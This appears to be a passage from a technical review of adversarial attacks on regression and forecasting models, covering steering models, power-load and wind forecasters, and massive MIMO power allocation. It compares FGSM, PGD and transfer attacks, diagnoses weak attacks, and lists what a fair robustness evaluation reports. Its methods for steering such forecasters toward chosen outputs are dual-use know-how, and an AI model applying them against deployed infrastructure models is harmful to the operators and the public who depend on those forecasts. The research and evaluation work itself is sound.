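The tenth power amplifies small differences in remaining loss. If steering still has 95% of its initial loss and acceleration has 78%, the desired gradient for steering is about seven times as large as the one for acceleration.

The table compares the average shifts from this attack with those from the same attack with fixed, equal weights. It also includes FGSM with equal weights. A negative number means that the model accelerated less.

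| Driving model | FGSM | Iterative, equal weights | Iterative, adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CILRS | 1.0°, 10.8 km/h | 22.2°, 21.9 km/h | 29.2°, 22.3 km/h |
| CILR | 0.7°, 7.4 km/h | 22.6°, 17.4 km/h | 25.6°, 19.6 km/h |
| MotionTransformer | 1.1°, −0.4 km/h | 3.1°, 1.1 km/h | 3.5°, 11.0 km/h |

On CILRS, the equal-weight iterative attack had twice the effect of FGSM on acceleration and 22 times the effect on steering. FGSM was weaker even though it could change each frame differently, which should have helped. The gap was probably larger for steering because acceleration had the larger gradient at the start and determined most of the signs in FGSM's only step.

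One of the CILRS videos, in which the car stops behind a black car, fits this explanation. Early in the iterative attack, the acceleration error grew quickly while steering hardly changed. The adaptive weights then moved toward steering and settled after about 600 steps. The final steering shift was 18.6°, compared with 9.6° for equal weights, and the acceleration shift was almost the same with either weighting.

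Zhang and colleagues also found that attacking both outputs worked better than attacking either one alone. On CILRS, the combined attack shifted steering by 29.2°, compared with 23.7° for an attack on steering alone. They conclude that the two objectives complement each other.

The best possible steering-only attack would shift steering at least as far as the combined attack did, because the input change that produced the combined attack's 29.2° shift was also available to it. The steering-only attack therefore either failed to find that change or minimised a loss that didn't match the score. The loss puts extra weight on frames where the attack has made little progress, while the score is a plain average over all frames. The second objective may have helped by moving the search away from a poor solution. Starting the steering-only attack from the combined attack's result would test this.

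The adaptive weights would have to change to work with exact targets. Step 1 divides by the initial loss, which is zero for any output that should stay where it is, like the southern forecast or the weather outside the chosen city. The attacker could instead choose a tolerance for each output and divide the output's distance from its target by that tolerance before squaring it. With tolerances of 1° for steering and 2 km/h for speed, errors of 1° and 2 km/h would count equally in the loss, whatever units the model uses.

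## How can one tell a robust model from a weak attack?

A successful attack shows that the model is vulnerable, because it finds an input within the budget that moves the prediction to the target. When an attack fails, either no such input exists or the search missed it. On a linear model with one output, if the target is out of reach, the smallest possible target error is d − S, where d is the original prediction's distance from the target and S is the largest shift the budget allows. One can therefore check whether the attack reached that minimum. On other models, the evidence has to come from testing the attack.

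### How a search misses an input that exists

| Cause | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Too few steps | The target error is still falling at the last step | Double the number of steps, first at the same step size and then at half of it |
| Steps too long for a near target | The prediction jumps back and forth across the target | Try several step sizes and keep the best point |
| Vanishing gradients | Many gradient entries are exactly zero and the input hardly changes | Start from random points, or attack the value before a saturated output function |
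| Misleading gradients | Random noise or a gradient-free search gets closer than PGD | Compare the gradient with measured changes in the prediction |
| Discretised inputs | The gradient is zero or missing, although changing the input changes the prediction | Ignore the rounding when computing gradients, or search without them |
| Wrong loss | The loss falls while the target error stays the same or rises | Plot both at every step |

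A plot of the target error after each step reveals several of these problems, but it has to show individual inputs. If half the predictions swing up while the other half swing down, their average can look like smooth convergence.

A flat curve is harder to interpret, because an attack also stops improving when it runs out of budget. To separate the two cases, the attacker can multiply each input's absolute gradient by the distance that input can still move in the useful direction, and add the results. In the earlier example with gradient (0.5, −0.3, 0.2) and ε = 0.1, suppose an attack on a distant target stops after changing the inputs by 0.1, −0.1 and 0.02. Only the third input can still move usefully, by 0.08, so the sum is 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.016. This equals the gap between the current prediction, 2.084, and the best possible one, 2.10.

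On a curved model, a sum of zero doesn't prove that the attack found the best input. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* points out that gradient-based search also stops at saddle points, where the gradient is zero but some directions still lead to improvement. For example, if the prediction is 2 + 4δ₁δ₂, both gradients are zero at the original input, so PGD never moves, even though raising both inputs by 0.1 would increase the prediction from 2 to 2.04. PGD does reach that point if it starts from (0.01, 0.02).

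Gradients can also vanish through rounding. Some regression models end in a sigmoid function, which keeps the output p between 0 and 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sigmoid of 20 rounds to exactly 1, so its computed derivative, p(1 − p), is exactly 0. The attacker can avoid this by attacking the sigmoid's input instead and replacing the target y' with log(y'/(1 − y')).

To test for misleading gradients, the attacker can move the input a very short distance h along a direction v, then the same distance the other way, and compare

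(f(x + hv) − f(x − hv)) / 2h

with the slope the gradient predicts, g · v. If the two disagree even for tiny h, the gradient is wrong or the model is jumping between values. If they agree for tiny h and disagree when h is close to ε, the model is curved, and more steps may help. Agreement at one point doesn't rule out jumps elsewhere, so a gradient-free search is still worth running, as it was on TimeMoE.

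If a model rounds temperatures to whole degrees, its true gradient is zero almost everywhere, but the attacker can compute gradients as if there were no rounding and still round when making predictions. Rounding can also spoil an attack that has already succeeded. In the load example, changing all 24 temperatures by one degree can move the forecast by 48 megawatts. Storing the altered temperatures to the nearest 0.1 degree changes each by up to 0.05 degrees, which can shift the forecast by up to 2.4 megawatts, so the attacker should measure the target error after rounding.

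### How the measure of success changes the ranking

Suppose an attacker tries to raise four load forecasts from 900 to 950 megawatts, with these invented results:

| Forecast | After FGSM | After PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962 | 949 |
| 2 | 964 | 948 |
| 3 | 958 | 949 |
| 4 | 956 | 900 |

FGSM overshoots slightly every time. PGD almost hits the target three times and gets stuck on the fourth forecast.

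| Measure | FGSM | PGD | Apparently better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean target error | 10 MW | 13.5 MW | FGSM |
| Median target error | 10 MW | 1.5 MW | PGD |
| Within 5 MW of the target | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | PGD |
| Within 20 MW of the target | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | FGSM |
| At or above 950 MW | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | FGSM |
| Mean error to the truth, if the true load is 900 MW | 60 MW | 36.5 MW | FGSM |
| Mean error to the truth, if the true load is 960 MW | 3 MW | 23.5 MW | PGD |

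When an attack aims for an exact output, researchers should measure its success by target error, the distance between the model's output and the target. The median target error and the share of outputs within a set tolerance of the target describe success better than the mean error alone. Researchers should choose the tolerance to suit the attacker's purpose before they see the results. The share of outputs past a threshold is a poor measure for an exact target because it counts every overshoot as a success and every near miss as a failure. Error relative to the true value is also a poor measure because it depends on whether the original forecast was too high or too low, which has nothing to do with the attacker's aim.

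The fourth forecast also shows why attacks should be combined input by input. PGD's failure there could be mistaken for robustness, but FGSM produced an input within the same budget that brings the forecast to 956. Keeping the better of the two attacks' results for each forecast reduces the mean target error to 2.5 megawatts.

### A score for the model's owner

Heinrich and colleagues argue that target error alone is not enough for the owner of a model, because an attack can miss its target and still ruin the forecast. Their Total Adversarial Robustness Score (TARS) combines both concerns. Let R(a, b) be the root mean squared error between two series, y the truth and y' the target. The two parts of the score are

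PRS = min(1, exp(1 − R(f(x + δ), y) / R(f(x), y))),

DRS = min(1, exp(1 − R(f(x), y') / R(f(x + δ), y'))).

The performance score (PRS) falls as the forecast gets worse. The deformation score (DRS) is the score from the earlier discussion of target distance, and it falls as the forecast approaches the target. A tiny constant in each denominator prevents division by zero. The total is

TARS = (1 + β²) · PRS · DRS / (β² · PRS + DRS).

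With β = 1, this is the harmonic mean, which is low whenever either part is low. A larger β gives more weight to DRS. If the target is a range, the distance to the range replaces the distance to y'.

Suppose the true wind power is 0.50 of capacity, the model predicts 0.55 and the attacker wants 0.60.

| Forecast after the attack | PRS | DRS | TARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
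| 0.60 | 0.37 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.09 |

An attack that overshoots to 0.70 gets a TARS almost as low as one that hits the target. A low score is reasonable for the model's owner, because the forecast is now badly wrong, but it makes TARS a poor way to compare FGSM with PGD. TARS also can't distinguish between two accurate attacks. If one leaves a tenth of the original distance and the other a hundredth, the DRS rounds to 0.000 for both.

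TARS also penalises accurate models, because PRS measures damage relative to the original error. An attack that adds 2.4 percentage points to an error of 12.9% gives a PRS of 0.83, but one that adds as much to an error of 5.24% gives 0.63.

### Wind farms and weather maps

Heinrich and colleagues used the score on two kinds of forecasting model. One is an LSTM that predicts a single wind farm's output for the next eight hours from the past 12 hours of output and eight forecast wind speeds. They trained one for each of ten Australian farms. The other is a convolutional neural network (CNN), a type of network designed for images, which predicts wind power for all of Germany. For each hour, it takes five wind maps with 8,500 cells each as input. They trained eight CNNs on different stretches of data.

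The attacks could change only the wind speeds. PGD started from the original input and took 100 steps of size 2ε/100, with ε = 0.15. Random starts had made no significant difference in preliminary tests. For comparison, Heinrich and colleagues also tried 100 random changes per input and kept the most damaging one.

They then retrained both kinds of model with adversarial training, replacing every training example with a version altered by untargeted PGD. The table gives errors as percentages of installed capacity, and the third error column uses untargeted PGD. The last two columns give the range of average TARS over four exact targets and four target ranges.

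| Model and training | Error, no attack | Error, noise | Error, PGD | TARS, exact targets | TARS, target ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, ordinary | 12.90 | 13.01 | 15.30 | 0.86–0.90 | 0.78–0.84 |
| LSTM, adversarial | 13.24 | 13.29 | 14.99 | 0.90–0.93 | 0.82–0.88 |
| CNN, ordinary | 5.24 | 5.22 | 46.18 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.01–0.10 |
| CNN, adversarial | 6.22 | 6.21 | 7.77 | 0.69–0.79 | 0.46–0.67 |

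The ordinary CNN is not robust. A change within the budget should alter a reference turbine's output by at most 10% of its rated power, but PGD raised the CNN's error by 41 points. Heinrich and colleagues suspect the large number of inputs. The CNN takes in 42,500 wind speeds for each hour it predicts, and the one-step reach S grows with the number of inputs.

The LSTM's good scores could have come from a weak attack, but two checks make that less likely. Heinrich and colleagues chose the number of steps so that doubling it did not make the attack more successful. They also raised the budget on an example forecast, and at ε = 3.0 the forecast closely followed the target. An attack that works at a large budget has usable gradients, so its failure at ε = 0.15 is probably due to the model's robustness. The altered wind speeds also often took on the shape of the attacked forecast, as expected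 if the model has learned that more wind means more power.

The step-doubling check, however, can't show whether the search needed to travel further. The step size was 2ε/T, so doubling T halved the size of each step and left the total distance at 2ε. The check can only show whether the steps were too coarse. A search might need to travel further on a model where inputs have to change direction several times.

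It is less certain that the adversarially trained CNN is robust. It resisted attacks toward chosen targets even though it was trained only on untargeted ones, and PGD still did more damage than noise, so its gradients remain informative. But the training and the test used the same algorithm at the same budget, and some individual forecasts remained vulnerable. Two easy additional tests would be to attack it with changes computed on the ordinary CNN and with a gradient-free search.

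### One defence against one step and ten

Nguyen and Raff tested a defence against FGSM and PGD, again with untargeted attacks. Both attacks could change the input by at most 0.1. FGSM took one step of 0.1, while PGD started from the original input and took ten steps of 0.025, more than enough to reach that limit.

During training, the defence samples 100 points near each example and compares the model's predictions there with its prediction for the example. It penalises the model only when the difference exceeds the gap between the example's true outcome and that of its nearest neighbour.

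Nguyen and Raff used small networks with one hidden layer and retrained each one six times. The table gives the mean squared error under attack.

| Prediction task | No defence, FGSM | No defence, PGD | Defence, FGSM | Defence, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 48.3 | 48.9 | 24.8 | 25.0 |
| Murders per community | 2,010 | 2,010 | 286 | 287 |
| Position of a CT scan slice | 516 | 522 | 317 | 321 |
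| Malware risk | 0.278 | 0.322 | 0.217 | 0.251 |
| Ship compressor decay | 0.0172 | 0.0173 | 0.0116 | 0.0118 |
| Ship turbine decay | 0.0132 | 0.0132 | 0.0126 | 0.0127 |

On every task, the defence reduced the error by the same percentage under FGSM as under PGD, to within one percentage point. For turbine decay, though, the reduction was only about 4%, far less than the variation between retrained networks.

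This agreement is weaker evidence for the defence than it seems. On five of the six tasks, PGD did only about 1% more damage than FGSM even without the defence, so these networks are probably close to linear within the perturbation budget. PGD's ten steps then end up near the same input as FGSM's single step, and testing with both adds little information. On the sixth task, malware risk, PGD left about 16% more error than FGSM both with and without the defence.

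For malware risk, Nguyen and Raff compared their defence with gradient regularization, which penalises large input gradients during training. The model trained with gradient regularization had an error of 0.169 under FGSM and 0.157 under PGD. The lower PGD error is a warning sign, because FGSM's altered inputs also lie within PGD's budget, so PGD should have been able to do at least as much damage. It must have missed more damaging inputs in some cases, and the model's true error under attack is at least 0.169.

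The tuning may explain this. The regularization strength was chosen to give the lowest error under PGD, which can favour a model on which PGD misses strong perturbations. Choosing the settings with one attack and reporting the results of another would reduce this risk. The network also ends in a sigmoid, which can flatten the gradients.

The error under attack also depends on both accuracy and robustness. For murders, the defence cut the error under PGD by 86%, but most of that came from better predictions, because the error without an attack fell from 1,840 to 252. The increase caused by the attack fell from 170 to 35. That increase isn't enough to judge a model either, because a model that ignores its input would be perfectly robust but useless. When Nguyen and Raff combined three defences on malware risk, PGD raised the error by only 0.013, but the error without an attack had nearly tripled,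 from 0.067 to 0.181.

### Borrowing another model's gradients

One can also test a white-box attack by computing an input change on a substitute model and applying it to the target. The substitute may have useful gradients where the target's vanish or point in unhelpful directions. If this change brings the target's prediction closer to the chosen output than the white-box attack does at the same budget, the white-box attack has missed a stronger change. The attacker can then continue from the changed input using the target's own gradients.

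How well the change carries over depends on how far the two models agree about the direction in which each input moves the output. Suppose both are close to linear, and let w be the share of the target model's total absolute gradient that belongs to inputs on which their signs disagree. A full sign step computed on the substitute then shifts the target model by

(1 − 2w) · S.

With w = 0, the borrowed step is as good as the model's own. With w = 0.5, it has no effect.

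An attack's precision transfers poorly from a substitute to the target model. Suppose the load forecaster has S = 24 megawatts, the substitute has the same reach, and w = 0.25. An attacker who wants to raise the forecast by 10 megawatts can shorten the step until the substitute's forecast rises by exactly that much, but the real forecast then rises by only 5. A full FGSM step raises the real forecast by 12, which is closer, but only by chance. Extra steps that bring the output closer to a chosen value therefore do so for the substitute's output. An attacker who can query the target model could correct this by trying the same change at several lengths.

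### When a borrowed attack fails

A weak result from an attack built on a substitute model is little evidence of robustness. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Power Allocation* (Manoj, Sadeghi and Larsson, 2021) studies massive MIMO, a mobile network technology in which base stations with many antennas serve several phones at once. Its regression networks use the phones' positions to decide how much power to send to each one. The attack alters these positions and succeeds if a station's total power exceeds its 500-milliwatt limit.

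The attacks were computed on a network with about 7,000 parameters and applied to one with about 202,000. The table gives the share of 500 samples on which the attack succeeded at ε = 0.2, which moves a phone by at most 28 centimetres. Its two rows are for different ways of combining the antennas' signals.

| Signal method | Noise | PGD from the substitute | PGD with the model's own gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
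| Maximal ratio | 9% | 25% | 85% |
| Minimum mean square error | 8–9% | 9% | 90% |

With the second method, the attack transferred from the substitute model did no better than noise, although a white-box attack could break the same model nine times out of ten. Even with the perturbation budget raised to 0.4, PGD from the substitute succeeded on 13% of samples and noise on 14%.

### When a borrowed attack wins

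*Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* reports the opposite result but doesn't comment on it. Its untargeted attacks on the forecasting model iTransformer often did more damage when they used gradients from FreTS, a simpler network. The table gives the increase in iTransformer's mean squared error.

| Data | Own gradients, FGSM | Own gradients, ten steps | FreTS gradients, FGSM | FreTS gradients, ten steps |
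|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformers | 4.6% | 4.5% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Electricity consumption | 8.7% | 5.8% | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| Road traffic | 4.1% | 4.1% | 3.3% | 3.3% |

The white-box attacks therefore understate how vulnerable iTransformer is on the first two datasets. The gradients were probably sound. Each hour of data appears in many overlapping input windows, but the experiment allowed only one change per hour, so it picked one window's change at random. If iTransformer's gradients vary more between windows than those of FreTS, this mixing would weaken the attack based on iTransformer's gradients more than the one based on FreTS's.

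Results from the paper's new method support this explanation. The method adds up the gradients from all windows that contain a given hour, then chooses the change to that hour. On electricity consumption, it raised iTransformer's error by 55.6% with iTransformer's own gradients and by 17.5% with gradients from FreTS.

### Do extra steps help on a substitute?

In the same forecasting experiments, extra steps didn't help on average when the attack was transferred to another model. FGSM raised the other models' errors by 4.3% on the transformer data, 4.4% on electricity consumption and 0.6% on traffic. Ten steps from the original input raised them by 4.2%, 3.7% and 0.6%. Extra steps hurt transfer most clearly on electricity consumption with a substitute model called TimesNet. Ten steps raised TimesNet's own error slightly more than FGSM did (6.9% against 6.6%), but raised the other models' errors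 less (2.1% against 3.8%). The later steps seem to have exploited features that only TimesNet has.

The massive MIMO results are mixed. With the maximal-ratio method, FGSM and the iterated attacks all succeeded on 25% of samples at ε = 0.2, but at 0.4 an iterated attack with momentum did best, at 59%. Meng and colleagues found that their iterated attacks on reaction-time predictions also worked when transferred between the linear model and the neural network, though less well than on the model they were designed for. They had no single-step attack for comparison.

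A battery study suggests when the extra steps are worth taking, although its models are classifiers. Min, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *Generating imperceptible adversarial examples via low-frequency aware transfer attacks*, attacked networks that use a battery's voltage to place it in one of three stages of life. The F1 score measures how well the model identifies the stages, so a lower score means a stronger attack. The score was nearly 1 without an attack. PGD took ten steps of ε/5 from a random start, enough to move from one end of the allowed range to the other. The table gives results for attacks meant to cause any wrong label.

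| Substitute → target model | F1 after FGSM | F1 after PGD |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM → GRU | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| GRU → LSTM | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| LSTM → Informer | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| One-dimensional CNN → Informer | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Average of all 42 pairs | 0.62 | 0.62 |

GRUs are close relatives of LSTMs, while Informer is a Transformer. Extra steps made the attack far stronger between the two related networks but weaker on Informer. When Min and colleagues aimed at a chosen stage, the average score was 0.62 after FGSM and 0.67 after PGD, so the extra steps slightly weakened the attack overall. Anyone checking an attack with a substitute model should therefore try both one step and many, and choose a substitute that resembles the target model.

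### What a fair comparison should report

- The model's error without an attack, in the units of the output.
- The rule for choosing targets, the target distances, and how they compare with the one-step reach S.
- The budget in physical units, the norm, and which inputs the attacker may change.
- Each attack's loss, step size, number of steps and starting points, and whether it returns its best point or its last.
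- The number of gradients and predictions each attack used.
- The median target error, the share of cases within a tolerance fixed in advance, and how many predictions ended above and below the target.
- Results for random noise, a shortened single step, and at least one attack that doesn't use the model's own gradients.
- The effect of doubling the steps, and of raising the budget until the attack succeeds.
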